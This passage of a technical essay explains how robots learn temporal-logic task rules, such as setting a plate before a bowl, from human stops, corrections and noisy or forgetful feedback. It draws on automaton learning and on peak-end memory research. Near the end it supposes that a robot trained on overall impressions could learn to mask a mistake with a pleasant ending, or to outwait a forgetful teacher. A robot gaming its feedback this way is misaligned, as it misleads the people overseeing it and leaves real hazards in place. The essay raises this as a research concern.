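When a robot asks a question, the robot chooses what the person judges. With a correction, the person chooses.

Suppose the plate has to go down before the bowl, the fork can go down at any point, and the robot plans "fork, bowl, plate". If the person watches to the end and says "no", the robot learns only that something was wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) uses a score for the whole episode instead. A score gives more detail than a yes or no and can reflect the entire history, but it doesn't show which step was wrong either.

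If the person instead catches the arm as it puts down the bowl, and then sets out the plate and the bowl by hand, the robot gets three pieces of evidence:

- The moment of the intervention: the person let the fork pass, so after "fork" the robot could still have finished acceptably. After "fork, bowl", perhaps it no longer could.
- The behaviour replaced: the robot's plan, "fork, bowl, plate", was unacceptable.
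- The replacement: "fork, plate, bowl" is acceptable.

The table shows which rules fit each kind of evidence.

| Candidate rule | "No" at the end | Stop at the bowl | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fork: G ¬fork | fits | doesn't fit | doesn't fit |
| Plate before fork: ¬fork U plate | fits | doesn't fit | doesn't fit |
| No bowl: G ¬bowl | fits | fits | doesn't fit |
| Bowl last: FG bowl | fits | doesn't fit | fits |
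| Plate before bowl: ¬bowl U plate | fits | fits | fits |

A "no" at the end leaves all five rules possible. Only the correct rule fits both the stop and the replacement.

The robot can use formula progression to check whether a candidate formula fits the stop. The formula that remains after "fork" must be satisfiable, and the one that remains after "fork, bowl" must be unsatisfiable. The candidate ¬bowl U plate fits because the fork leaves it unchanged and the bowl turns it into "false".

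Read this way, a stop covers every possible continuation of the trace so far, while a label covers only one trace. In the L* example, one stop at the bowl would have answered all seven questions the learner asked about traces that began with a bowl.

Stops are much less useful for finding omissions. If the rule is only F plate, no step makes the task impossible to complete, so the person has no reason to intervene until the robot stops working.

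### When a step is beyond rescue

Appelgren and Lascarides (2020), in *Interactive task learning via embodied corrective feedback*, define a correction almost exactly this way. Their simulated robot stacks ten coloured blocks into towers without knowing all the rules, one of which might be that every red block must be on a blue block. Blocks can only be added on top, so within a tower this rule means that a red block has to come straight after a blue one. The simulated teacher corrects an action if every valid plan would have to undo it.

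An action can meet this condition in two ways. Putting a red block on a green one breaks the rule directly. Putting a green block on the last free blue one doesn't break it yet, but leaves a red block on the table with no block it may be placed on. A learner that ignored the remaining blocks might conclude that green must never go on blue. Someone might also stop a robot from putting the last clean plate in the dishwasher, even though no rule about the table forbids it. The learner needs to check which continuations are possible in the kitchen as well as which ones the formula allows.

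Taking a block off a tower repairs the mistake completely, but it is less clear how undoing a step changes the history. If the bowl has already touched the table when the person lifts it away, the full record is "fork, bowl, plate, bowl". That trace breaks the rule, so a learner that took it as an example of good behaviour would discard the correct candidate. The learner has to treat the removal as resetting the trace to "fork". This is reasonable for a bowl, but not for soup that the robot has already poured.

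The behaviour that a correction replaces can also be uncertain, because the person has to guess the robot's plan. If someone stops the arm because it seems to be taking a bowl to the empty table, but the robot was moving the bowl to a shelf, the person has not rejected the robot's actual plan.

### Late, cautious and stylistic corrections

People also react late. If the robot puts down a fork, a bowl and a spoon in quick succession, the person may stop it at the spoon when the mistake was the bowl. A robot that took the correction literally would conclude that the bowl was fine and the spoon was wrong, and so would reject the correct rule.

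The robot's belief about the task can allow for this delay. Suppose a person stops the robot at the step that breaks the rule 70% of the time, one step late 20% of the time, and needlessly at any given step 2% of the time. The stop at the spoon then favours "no spoon" over "plate before bowl" by about 7 to 2. If the person stops the next execution at the bowl, before any spoon appears, that stop favours "plate before bowl" by about 35 to 1. Together, the two corrections favour "plate before bowl" by 10 to 1.

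*Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2021) builds this kind of doubt into a block-stacking robot. The robot observes the teacher's correction but has to infer whether it fits the latest action. When the simulated teacher missed some direct violations and objected to some correct actions, a robot that treated every correction as valid sometimes failed to learn the task at all. The robot that allowed for mistakes was much more stable, although the researchers had given it the teacher's true error rates.

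*GAINS* (2026) presents a method for robots that people can take over during training. Reaction delays and subjective judgment can lead people to intervene at different times in similar situations, so the method learns a distribution of possible outcomes rather than trying to estimate the delay.

People may also step in when no single action is to blame. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot as it learned three manipulation tasks, about 200,000 steps in all. They estimated the value of each situation and action using policies they had trained separately. When people took over, the robot's actions were about as good as at other times, but the estimated value had stopped rising or had begun to fall in the preceding steps.

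In the resulting model, the chance of an intervention depends on whether the value has risen enough over the last k steps. Simulated people who followed the model ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real people did, though the researchers had tuned k and the threshold on real data. For a specification learner, the finding means a stop may have nothing to do with a violation. A person may take the bowl from a robot that has been hovering over the table for ten seconds, even if the plate is already down.

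In this study, the trained robot's actions often had estimated values equal to or higher than those of the replacements in the same situations. Teegavarapu and colleagues think this is because the tasks had several good solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. A replacement is therefore good evidence that one execution is acceptable, but weaker evidence that the robot's plan was unacceptable. The person may simply like one more than the other, as with a preference query.

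Other corrections concern how the robot performs an action. *TIMID* (2026), which detects mistakes in videos of robots, distinguishes badly executed actions, such as a failed grasp, from procedural mistakes, in which each action may be fine but the sequence violates an LTL formula. If someone stops a robot that is about to slam a bowl down next to the plate, a learner that records the sequence "plate, bowl" as unacceptable has mistaken an execution error for a procedural one.

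The replacement can reveal this confusion. If the person guides the bowl down gently, the plan and the replacement both produce the trace "plate, bowl". No formula over these propositions can accept one and reject the other, so the correction can't be about the order, and the learner should keep its ordering rule unchanged.

### Preferences from before and after the intervention

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) use the behaviour before and after an intervention. Their data are 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They turn each correction into pairs in which one moment or path should score higher than the other, and use these pairs to learn a value function, which scores the robot's behaviour at each moment.

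After the intervention, the person's path should score higher than the path the robot had planned. Wang and Fitzgerald either compare the two paths as wholes or divide each into 30 points and compare the points one by one. For the time before the intervention, they test two hypotheses:

- Steady decline: each moment scores lower than the one before, until the person steps in.
- Peak, then drop: the score rises while the robot seems to be making progress, then falls. The learner has to estimate when the peak occurred.

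They evaluated the value functions on two tasks. In goal inference, the learner had to work out where the robot should have been going. This was measured by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match with the target distribution. In forecasting, the learner had to predict when the person would intervene. The table shows average errors from the runs they used to select their settings.

| Source of the pairs | Goal inference (KL divergence) | Forecasting error |
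|---|---|---|
| After: whole paths | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| After: point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Before: steady decline | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Before: peak, then drop | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

People's actions after they stepped in were the best guide to the goal, and the steady-decline pairs gave the best forecasts. In the final comparison, combining these two sources was among the best methods on both tasks, but it was not significantly better than the best single source on either. The combination did about as well on people whose corrections were not in its training data.

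To check that the forecasts depended on timing, Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the order of the scores. This increased the error for five of the six methods they compared. The exception was the point-by-point method, which learns nothing from the period before the intervention.

These results don't establish that people's opinion of a robot declines steadily. The training also rewarded each value function for identifying the true goal, so a score can be useful without matching what anyone was thinking. Every execution in the data ended in a correction, so the forecasts covered when a person would intervene, not whether they would. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the scores to control a robot.

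The method learns value functions rather than automata. Its inputs describe the arm's motion, such as its direction and distance from the goal. Because no input records whether a plate was put down earlier, the method can't express the plate-and-bowl rule. A specification learner could still build pairs the same way, treating each replacement as if the person had preferred it to the robot's plan in a preference query. An estimate of when the score began to fall might also help the learner decide how far back to look for a violation.

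### Physical corrections that no candidate explains

Earlier work on physical corrections paid more attention to how people push a robot than to when. A typical robot in these studies plans its path by minimising a weighted sum of features, such as speed and the distance between a cup and the table. When a person pushes the arm, the robot estimates the path they want and changes its weights:

new weights = old weights − α · (features of the new path − features of the old path),

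where α sets the size of the change. If the push brings the cup closer to the table, the robot puts a higher penalty on distance from the table.

A push meant to lower the cup may also tilt it, and the robot would then learn something about tilting that the person never intended. In 2018, Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues proposed learning about only one feature from each push. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) reports that this worked better in simulations where the person's corrections were noisy. Without it, the simulated person kept altering things that were already right. In the paper's user study, the approach seemed more useful when people had several parts of the task to correct. A specification learner could likewise change one clause at a time.

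People may also need several pushes to make one point. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, found that people conveyed their goals better when the robot interpreted the pushes as a sequence than when it treated each push separately or looked only at the final path. For example, when someone moves a bowl aside and then guides the arm to a plate, the first push makes sense only in light of the second.

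All these methods assume that the robot's features include whatever the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the robot a way to test this assumption. The robot compares the effort of a push with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount. For example, if a mostly sideways push lowers a cup a little, pushing straight down would have lowered it as much with less effort, so the person probably wanted something else. The robot then multiplies the change in its weights by the probability that its features can explain the push. If none of its hypotheses explains the push, the robot can ignore it or ask what the person meant.

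In a user study, 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot's features did not include the one that needed correcting. In those tasks, a robot that estimated its confidence in its features ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that always trusted them. In the other tasks, the difference was not significant.

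The method can fail when a wrong explanation happens to fit. Bobu and colleagues also asked people to show a robot how to keep a cup away from their bodies. The robot could represent distance from a laptop but not distance from people. Some of the demonstrated paths also avoided the laptop, and from these the robot confidently inferred that distance from the laptop mattered. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow as robots consider more hypotheses, because a wrong one is then more likely to fit by accident.

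Temporal formulas are so expressive that, with no size limit, some formula fits any set of labeled traces that doesn't contain a contradiction. A specification learner can therefore fit the person's answers and corrections even when it lacks a proposition the task depends on. The clearest sign that a proposition is missing is two identical traces with opposite labels. Suppose the person accepts "plate, bowl" on Monday but stops the robot at the bowl on Tuesday because that bowl is cracked. No rule about plates and bowls can explain both reactions, so the learner needs a new proposition, "the bowl is cracked", unless one of the reactions was a mistake. A sudden need for a much longer formula would be a weaker sign that a proposition is missing.

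### "No, because …"

A robot can discover a missing proposition most easily when the person names it. The block-stacking robot starts without any words for colours and sees only numerical colour values. When the teacher objects, "No, red blocks should be on blue blocks", the robot adds "red" and "blue" to its vocabulary and begins to consider the rules that these words let it express.

The sentence could mean that every red block needs a blue block under it, or that every blue block needs a red block on top. If the robot knows either the blocks' colours or which rule its last action broke, it can work out the other. If it knows neither, it asks a question such as "Is the top block red?" and can work out both from either answer.

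The robot initially gives each rule a 10% chance of applying and adopts it once the probability exceeds 50%. Appelgren and Lascarides compared this robot with one that used only the teacher's "no" and pointing, and with one that learned nothing from one problem to the next. The table gives the average number of mistakes over 50 tower-building problems.

| Hidden rules | No learning | "No" and pointing | Full sentence |
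|---|---|---|---|
| One about placement, one limiting a colour | 200 | 75 | 15 |
| Two about placement | 242 | 100 | 26 |
| Three about placement | 288 | 126 | 38 |

Explanations reduced mistakes by at least two-thirds compared with a bare "no". The robot also learned from silence, concluding that its last action had broken no rule if the teacher did not object. When both readings of the same sentence applied, learning from silence reduced the average number of mistakes from 17.7 to 12.8. But the simulated teacher in these tests was always truthful and never missed a mistake, whereas a real person may be silent only because they were looking away.

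Explanations can be incomplete too. In Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, the teacher may say "No, do it quickly" when the robot is handling a red square. The rule may apply to red things, to squares, or only to red squares. The robot keeps a count for and against each rule, and its belief in a rule is

count for / (count for + count against).

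The correction adds one to the count for all three rules. If the robot then handles a red circle slowly and the teacher says "yes", that adds one to the count against the rule about red things. When the robot is unsure of the colour, it adds a fraction instead of one. Because these rules are about manner, the robot can learn from a correction of its manner without changing its rules about order.

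*SECURE* (2024) extends this line of work to robots whose model of the world lacks concepts they need. If the robot picks up an apple, treating it as a "granny smith", and a person objects, the robot learns that the apple is not a granny smith, even if it didn't know the term before.

### Revising the specification

A learner can respond to a correction in three main ways:

- Add labeled traces. The robot's plan becomes a negative example and the completed replacement a positive one. Roy and Huang's learner could use these labels directly, but a correction of style or a late reaction could make it permanently discard the correct formula.
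- Reweight the belief. The learner estimates how likely the correction would be under each candidate, allowing for delays and needless stops. This is safer, but it requires a model of when people intervene.
- Add a proposition, if no candidate explains the correction. Earlier traces then need new values for it, which the robot may not have recorded. It would have to check old video for cracked bowls, for example, or treat the values as unknown.

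An order rule can't explain a correction that leaves the trace unchanged, so it makes sense to check first whether the trace changed. If it did, reweighting the candidates seems the best default, along with asking the person a question if the correction is unlikely under every candidate.

Some recent systems let people correct the specification itself. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), engineers see a requirement as a diagram and can change its operators. In one example, replacing an F with an X repaired the formula. In *ARM-FM* (2025), language models write reward machines and people can comment on them. One comment led to the addition of a missing transition for losing progress. These corrections are precise, but the person has to find the error in the specification instead of in the robot's behaviour.

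*CohortFlow* (2026) comes closer to correction during a task, although it selects groups of patients from medical data and doesn't use temporal logic. When a user corrects it partway through, a language model identifies which requirements to add, remove or change, and the system leaves the rest unchanged. The same approach would suit a formula made of clauses joined by "and", because adding "plate before bowl" leaves the clause about forks intact. It is riskier for an automaton, where redirecting one transition can change the result for every trace that uses it.

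A revision in the middle of a task also raises the question of which rule applies to what has already happened. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026), a study of temporal specifications that AI systems propose to revise, judges each obligation by the version in force when it arose, even if a new version takes over before the obligation is met. It also activates a revision only after statistical tests. A household robot could apply the first idea when someone changes the rules halfway through dinner, but when a person catches its arm, it needs to respond immediately, without waiting for statistical tests.

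## How inconsistent and forgetful answers change the inferred automaton

Most of the learners described so far treat the teacher's answers as correct. When an answer is wrong, the effect on the learned rule depends on the cause:

- Random slip: the teacher gives the wrong answer by accident and would probably answer correctly if asked again.
- Persistent error: the teacher gives the same wrong answer every time the question comes up, but judges other executions correctly.
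- Systematic forgetting: the teacher loses track of earlier events, so the wrong answers follow a pattern.

L* asks about each trace only once and stores the answer, so a one-time slip does as much damage as a persistent error. If the teacher slips on 5% of answers, there is a 68% chance that at least one of the 22 answers in the plate-and-bowl example is wrong.

People's mistakes are often systematic. In the *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) user study, participants answered an active learner's questions about computer programs, and the wrong outputs they wrote revealed specific errors in their reasoning. Someone who has misunderstood a task will probably make the same mistake again.

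### One wrong answer in an exact learner

Suppose the correct automaton has n states and the teacher misjudges a single trace of m events. The teacher repeats this mistake consistently, including in equivalence queries. An exact learner then has to find an automaton that follows the correct rule on every trace except that one.

Adding a chain of m + 1 states to the correct n-state automaton can make it reproduce one wrong verdict on a trace of length m. The chain has one state for each beginning of the trace, from the empty trace to the whole of it, and its last state gives the wrong verdict. An execution follows the chain as long as it matches the trace. At the first difference, or if it continues past the end, it moves to the correct automaton. The new automaton therefore needs at most n + m + 1 states.

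Take the lenient plate-and-bowl rule, which has three states and only forbids a bowl before a plate. If the teacher wrongly rejects "plate, other, other, bowl", the limit is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. All eight states are necessary, because no two of them rule out the same continuations:

| History | What the automaton rejects from here |
|---|---|
| empty trace | a bowl before a plate, and exactly "plate, other, other, bowl" |
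| plate | exactly "other, other, bowl" |
| plate, other | exactly "other, bowl" |
| plate, other, other | exactly "bowl" |
| plate, other, other, bowl | stopping here |
| other | a bowl before a plate |
| plate, plate | nothing |
| bowl | everything |

The last three rows are the original states. The other five serve only to recognise one execution. If the robot adds any further event to that execution, the automaton accepts again.

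A wrong acceptance adds fewer states when the trace is short, but it can do more harm. If the teacher wrongly accepts "bowl", the automaton has five states and allows the robot to put a bowl on an empty table as long as it then stops. A robot planning to put out a bowl in as few steps as possible will put it on the empty table and stop.

L* learns an exception only if it comes across the trace. In the earlier example, none of its 22 membership queries was about "plate, other, other, bowl", but one was about "plate, other, bowl". Suppose the teacher wrongly rejects the second trace. The histories "plate" and "plate, bowl" had identical rows in the table, but adding "other, bowl" to each now gives different verdicts. L* treats the difference between these histories as one that still matters, so it adds a column and then more states. If the teacher always gives the shortest counterexample, L*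 ends with a seven-state automaton after 94 membership queries and three equivalence queries. Without the mistake, it needed three states, 22 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

### One wrong answer in a belief

A learner that keeps a belief over formulas can recover from a mistake, but some mistakes take more evidence to undo. In Bayesian specification inference, an accepted trace has likelihood 2^N / M under a candidate with N clauses that also accepts it. Suppose, for illustration, that the learner uses 0.01 / M when the candidate and the teacher disagree.

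Candidate 1 has three clauses and requires a plate before the bowl. Candidate 2 has two clauses and doesn't. If candidate 1 is correct, the teacher should reject "bowl":

| Teacher's verdict on "bowl" | Likelihood under candidate 1 | Likelihood under candidate 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts (wrong) | 0.01 / M | 4 / M | 400 to 1 for candidate 2 |
| rejects (right) | 8 / (7M) | 0.01 / M | 114 to 1 for candidate 1 |

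One wrong acceptance therefore outweighs one correct rejection by 3.5 to 1. The wrong acceptance lowers candidate 1's probability from the earlier prior of 0.3 to 0.001. One correct rejection then raises it to only 0.11, and a second raises it to 0.93.

An acceptance carries more weight than a rejection because the model assumes that acceptable traces are rare. The gap grows with the length of the formulas. If the candidates had 13 and 12 clauses, a wrong acceptance would favour the looser one by 409,600 to 1, while each correct rejection would favour the stricter one by only about 100 to 1. It would take three correct rejections to outweigh the mistake.

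The robot may also never ask about "bowl" again, because after the wrong acceptance it gives that trace a 99.9% chance of being acceptable.

A wrong answer doesn't always change the odds between the candidates, though. Both accept "plate, bowl", so if the teacher wrongly rejects it, the answer counts equally against both. The same answer would eliminate both from a version space.

### A teacher who forgets the plate

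Suppose the teacher knows the rule but remembers a plate for only k events. If a bowl is placed more than k events after the plate, the teacher thinks there was no plate and rejects the whole execution. This teacher always gives the same answer to the same question, so asking again doesn't reveal the problem.

L* will learn an automaton that fits these answers perfectly. It has k + 2 states: one for "no plate in memory", k that count down the events until the teacher forgets the plate, and one for "violated". This automaton requires every bowl to come within k events of a plate, a deadline that nobody wanted.

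With k = 2, the shortest trace the teacher gets wrong is "plate, other, other, bowl", the same trace as in the eight-state example. The forgetful teacher's automaton has only four states, so a learner that prefers small automata will choose an invented deadline over the correct rule with one exception, even if the exception is the right explanation.

The deadline makes the rule stricter, so a robot that follows it never lays a bowl before a plate. But if it lays a plate and then several pieces of cutlery, it has to lay another plate before it can add the bowl.

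Short questions don't reveal the fault, because the shortest trace the teacher misjudges is a plate, then k events without another plate, then a bowl. The teacher therefore judges every trace of up to k + 1 events correctly. With k = 3, the teacher answers all 22 earlier questions correctly, since none is longer than four events. L* then proposes the correct three-state automaton.

Testing this automaton on longer traces makes a false counterexample more likely. If the three kinds of event are equally likely, a teacher with k = 3 misjudges 3% of random five-event traces and 17% of random ten-event traces. Angluin's substitute for an equivalence query can use up to 74 random traces in its first test. If each has ten events, the correct automaton has about a one in a million chance of passing. The learner will almost certainly receive a false counterexample and replace the correct automaton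 with a five-state one that includes the deadline.

### A teacher who remembers only the last few events

The teacher in the previous example forgot plates but not violations. A teacher who sees or remembers only the last k events, and judges them as if nothing had come before, makes mistakes in both directions. With k = 3:

- "plate, other, other, bowl" looks like "other, other, bowl", so the teacher wrongly rejects it.
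- "bowl, plate, other, other" looks like "plate, other, other", so the teacher wrongly accepts it.

The second mistake is more serious, because the robot learns from it that a violation disappears after a few more events. A robot trained this way could put the bowl down first and then perform other actions until the violation no longer counted.

To imitate this forgetful teacher exactly, the robot also needs a much larger automaton than the correct rule, which takes only three states. The automaton has to track the order of plates and bowls among the last k events, because that order determines what the teacher will still remember as the oldest events drop out. Merging equivalent histories leaves 2^(k+1) − 2 states, or 14 for k = 3 and 62 for k = 5.

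### A teacher who judges by the worst moment and the ending

A third kind of teacher remembers how the execution felt. According to the peak-end rule in psychology, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end.

Suppose a bowl placed before any plate scores 8 for annoyance and every other event scores 0. The teacher averages the worst score and the last one, and accepts the execution if the result is at most 5. "Bowl" averages (8 + 8)/2 = 8, so the teacher rejects it. "Bowl, plate" contains the same mistake but ends with an event that scores 0, so it averages (8 + 0)/2 = 4 and the teacher accepts it.

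The automaton for this teacher has three states, like the correct one, so its size doesn't reveal the error. The only difference is that events can now lead out of the "violated" state. The learned rule rejects an execution only if it ends with a bowl that no plate preceded.

The result depends on how strict the teacher is. With a limit of 3 instead of 5, "bowl, plate" would still fail, and the learner would find the correct rule.

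### What people remember of an episode

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 students held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15°C. The extra 30 seconds were still unpleasant, but less so for most students. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the longer one. In a replication, 24 of 37 did.

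Seventeen of the 32 participants knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little effect on their choice. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people often ignore duration even when they remember it, a pattern known as duration neglect. A teacher may likewise remember that the bowl came first and still approve of the whole execution.

The same paper describes two earlier studies that are closer to watching a robot, because people judged someone else's experience. In one, doctors and nurses rated patients' discomfort after a colonoscopy. Their ratings depended mostly on the worst and final moments and not on the length of the procedure, which varied from 4 to 69 minutes. In the other, people read a series of discomfort scores recorded every five minutes. They judged 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it adds five minutes of discomfort to the same episode. These people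 had the scores in front of them, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

However, a preference for the longer episode doesn't prove that people ignore duration. *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2000) gives the example of someone who adds up the discomfort and then adds the change at the end. The totals are 15 + 3 = 18 for 2-5-8 and 19 − 4 = 15 for 2-5-8-4. This person counts every minute but still prefers the longer episode because the discomfort falls at the end.

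Ariely and Loewenstein also found that the type of question affects how much weight people give to duration. Their participants judged 27 annoying sounds that differed in duration and in how their loudness changed. When people rated each sound separately, duration had a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.44 for the peak and 0.39 for the end. When they chose between each sound and a standard one, the weights were 0.30 for duration, 0.36 for the peak and 0.35 for the end. This suggests that a teacher who compares two executions may give more weight to duration than one who scores each separately, although the experiments did not include yes-or-no labels.

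Later research supports the peak-end rule, but with a qualification. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and people's overall judgments (95% confidence interval 0.49–0.66). Duration had almost no effect. However, the plain average of all the moments predicted people's judgments about as well as the peak and end did.

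The average may work better for more varied experiences. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) showed 40 students a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes and found that average ratings of the scenes predicted the overall judgment better than the peak and end did (*From Experience to Memory*). Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* and conclude that the peak-end rule has the greatest advantage for emotionally intense experiences that divide clearly into parts. Setting a table has clear parts but is rarely intense, so the rule may have less advantage there.

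A teacher who judges executions by an average is even harder for an automaton learner. If the teacher accepts an execution whenever at most a quarter of its events are misplaced bowls, an exact learner would keep adding states, because no finite automaton can compare two counts that grow without limit.

All these studies asked how pleasant or unpleasant something was. Whether a plate came before a bowl is a factual question, and people may answer it accurately even if their overall impression follows the peak-end rule, so the findings are more relevant to scores and preferences than to yes-or-no labels. The wording of the question also matters. Scharbert and colleagues (2025) report in the *European Journal of Personality* that peak and end effects on judgments of well-being depended on whether the question was global or more specific.

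### Hidden state in the task or in the person

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, built a learner for scores that depend on history. They assume that a person watches an execution step by step and keeps some hidden information h in mind. At each step,

new h = δ(old h, situation, action)

reward = R(situation, action, new h),

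and the score of the whole execution is the sum of the rewards. If h has finitely many possible values, this is a reward machine. The learner sees only the executions and their total scores, so it has to infer h, δ and R together. It does this with a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next.

In one task, a treasure is worth nothing until the agent fetches a key, but the learner sees only the agent's position. The learner's mean squared error in predicting the total score was 0.39, compared with 7.76 for a model that scored each step separately.

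The hidden information could be a fact about the world, such as whether the agent has the key, or a fact about the person, such as their mood or a tendency to judge by the ending. Early and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same in both cases, so their learner would reproduce a peak-end bias as faithfully as it would learn whether the agent has the key.

The learner coped better with random errors. Early and colleagues swapped the scores of some executions in four of their five tasks. They had to swap at least 30% of the scores before the learner did as badly as the step-by-step model did with correct scores, except when predicting reward in a task where the treasure's value changed from negative to positive halfway through.

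All the scores came from a program, so the study shows that the method can find hidden state, but not what hidden state people have. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) provides some evidence from 50 real people who gave feedback on simulated agents. Similar or nearly identical stretches of behaviour received very different feedback at different times. *Pref-GUIDE* presents this as strong evidence that human feedback is inconsistent. It may be, but people who take earlier events into account would also judge identical stretches differently. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to compare feedback on executions that match from the beginning.

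### Random and structured errors in L*

*Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (Khmelnitsky, Haddad and colleagues, 2022) tested how L\* responds to different kinds of wrong answers and found that it handled random errors well and structured errors poorly. An extended version by Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024) gives more detailed results.

The researchers generated automata with 20 to 60 states and had an optimised version of L* learn them from a simulated teacher. They replaced the equivalence queries with random traces that averaged 99 events. They limited the learner to 250 rounds because errors usually made it impossible for any automaton to fit all the answers.

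In the first test, the teacher gave the wrong answer to a small, randomly chosen share of traces. It stored each answer and repeated it if asked again, so its errors were persistent. The table shows how often the learned automaton was wrong on random traces. The sizes come from a separate set of runs.

| Teacher's error rate | Learned automaton's error rate | Average number of states |
|---|---|---|
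| 1% | 12.6% | 183 |
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 142 |
| 0.25% | 0.33% | 95 |
| 0.15% | 0.03% | 77 |
| 0.1% | 0.006% | 67 |

L* therefore learned an automaton more accurate than the teacher only when fewer than about 1 in 400 answers were wrong. With a 1% error rate, the learned automaton was wrong more than 12 times as often as the teacher. People probably make more mistakes than that. Even the most accurate group in the studies by Greenman and colleagues misjudged whether a trace satisfied a formula about 2% of the time. But a household task would have fewer states and need fewer questions, so a person might well teach one without a mistake.

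The threshold was similar when the teacher sometimes mistook one event for another and then applied the rule correctly, like a person who misremembers a bowl as a plate.

For the structured errors, each event had a fixed number of points, and the teacher accepted every correct trace plus any trace whose points totaled zero or less. This resembles the averaging teacher, since an average is below a limit exactly when the scores add up to less than zero after the limit is subtracted from each. L* never learned an automaton more accurate than this teacher, however rare the errors were. When the points made 0.08% of the teacher's verdicts wrong, the learned automaton was wrong on 0.11% of traces. With random errors at a slightly higher rate, it was wrong on only 0.006%.

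Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the errors. They prove that randomly flipped answers almost certainly follow no pattern that any program could generate, so L* can't learn a rule for them. The state counts above suggest another reason. An isolated error can take m + 1 extra states to represent and affects only one trace, whereas forgetting the plate after three events takes two extra states and explains the verdicts on 17% of random ten-event traces. A learner that looks for shared structure will therefore find the forgetting long before the isolated errors.

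In another test, the teacher was unreliable only after a violation. The correct rule rejected everything that followed a certain sequence of three events, but the teacher accepted about half of those traces at random. The learned automaton was 1.2 to 1.3 times closer to the correct rule than to one that accepted all such traces. Accepting violations at random is therefore less harmful than accepting them according to a pattern, such as whenever the ending is good.

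These experiments all used simulated teachers, none of which had limited memory. Ye and colleagues leave random slips, where the answer can change when the question is repeated, to future work. Ameesh Shah and colleagues also tested their learner with wrong labels, but again in simulation. Researchers may not yet have measured how human teachers' forgetting changes a learned automaton. A simple way to do so could be to have people judge executions in which the gap between plate and bowl varies, and check whether wrong rejections become more common as the gap grows.

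*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises the related concern that people who compare different moments of the same execution may focus on short-term actions that are easy to judge and fail to convey what they want over longer periods. A specification learner would then miss the part of the rule that depends on history.

### When the judgment is an error and when it is the preference

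A household might want the bowl to go down soon after the plate, for example because the bowl contains hot soup. Its answers could be identical to those of a teacher who intends no deadline but forgets the plate after three events. L* would then learn the same five-state automaton from both, and no further membership query could distinguish the intended deadline from the mistake.

Reminding the teacher of what happened can help distinguish a forgetful answer from a deadline the teacher wants. If someone rejects "plate, other, other, other, bowl" but changes their mind when they see that the plate went down first, the rejection was an error. If they still reject it, they probably want the deadline.

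Ariely and Loewenstein use a similar test for principles of rational choice. Many people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A want to change their choices once someone explains the inconsistency. But people who learn that they preferred a sequence with a better ending to one with a higher total value usually keep their preference, so Ariely and Loewenstein hesitate to call it a bias. A better ending can also have value because people keep remembering the experience and may dread the next one less.

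Kahneman and colleagues disagree about the cold water. They doubt that anyone who had just finished the first 60 seconds would choose 30 more seconds of slightly warmer water over a dry towel. On this view, preferring the longer trial is a mistake, because people would reject the extra part if it were offered separately. They also see an ethical problem for doctors, who could make a procedure more painful in total but leave the patient with a better memory of it. *More pain or less?* (Broome, 1996) examines whether doctors should do this.

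A robot trained on overall impressions would face the same choice. It could learn to follow a mistake with something pleasant, such as lighting a candle, instead of learning to avoid the mistake. Early and colleagues ask whether an agent should learn to satisfy a person's bias or ignore it, and leave the question to others. The answer may depend on the rule's purpose. If the household only wants a pleasant dinner, a good ending may make up for a bowl set down too early. But the robot should not learn to make up for mistakes this way when the rule keeps knives away from a child, because a good ending does not reduce the danger.

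## Learning despite wrong, missing or contradictory answers

The learner can correct some wrong answers by asking again. It can detect others only by comparing them with further answers or with what happens when the robot acts. Most of these methods fail when a teacher always forgets in the same way.

### Asking again and taking the majority

Suppose the teacher answers wrongly with probability p, independently each time. If the learner asks the same question n times (an odd number) and takes the majority, the result is wrong with probability

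Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j answers are wrong. For three answers, this is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The table applies the formula to the 22 membership queries of the plate-and-bowl example, with an error rate of 5%.

| Answers per question | Chance that a majority is wrong | Chance of at least one error in 22 | Total answers |
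|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 68% | 22 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 15% | 66 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 110 |

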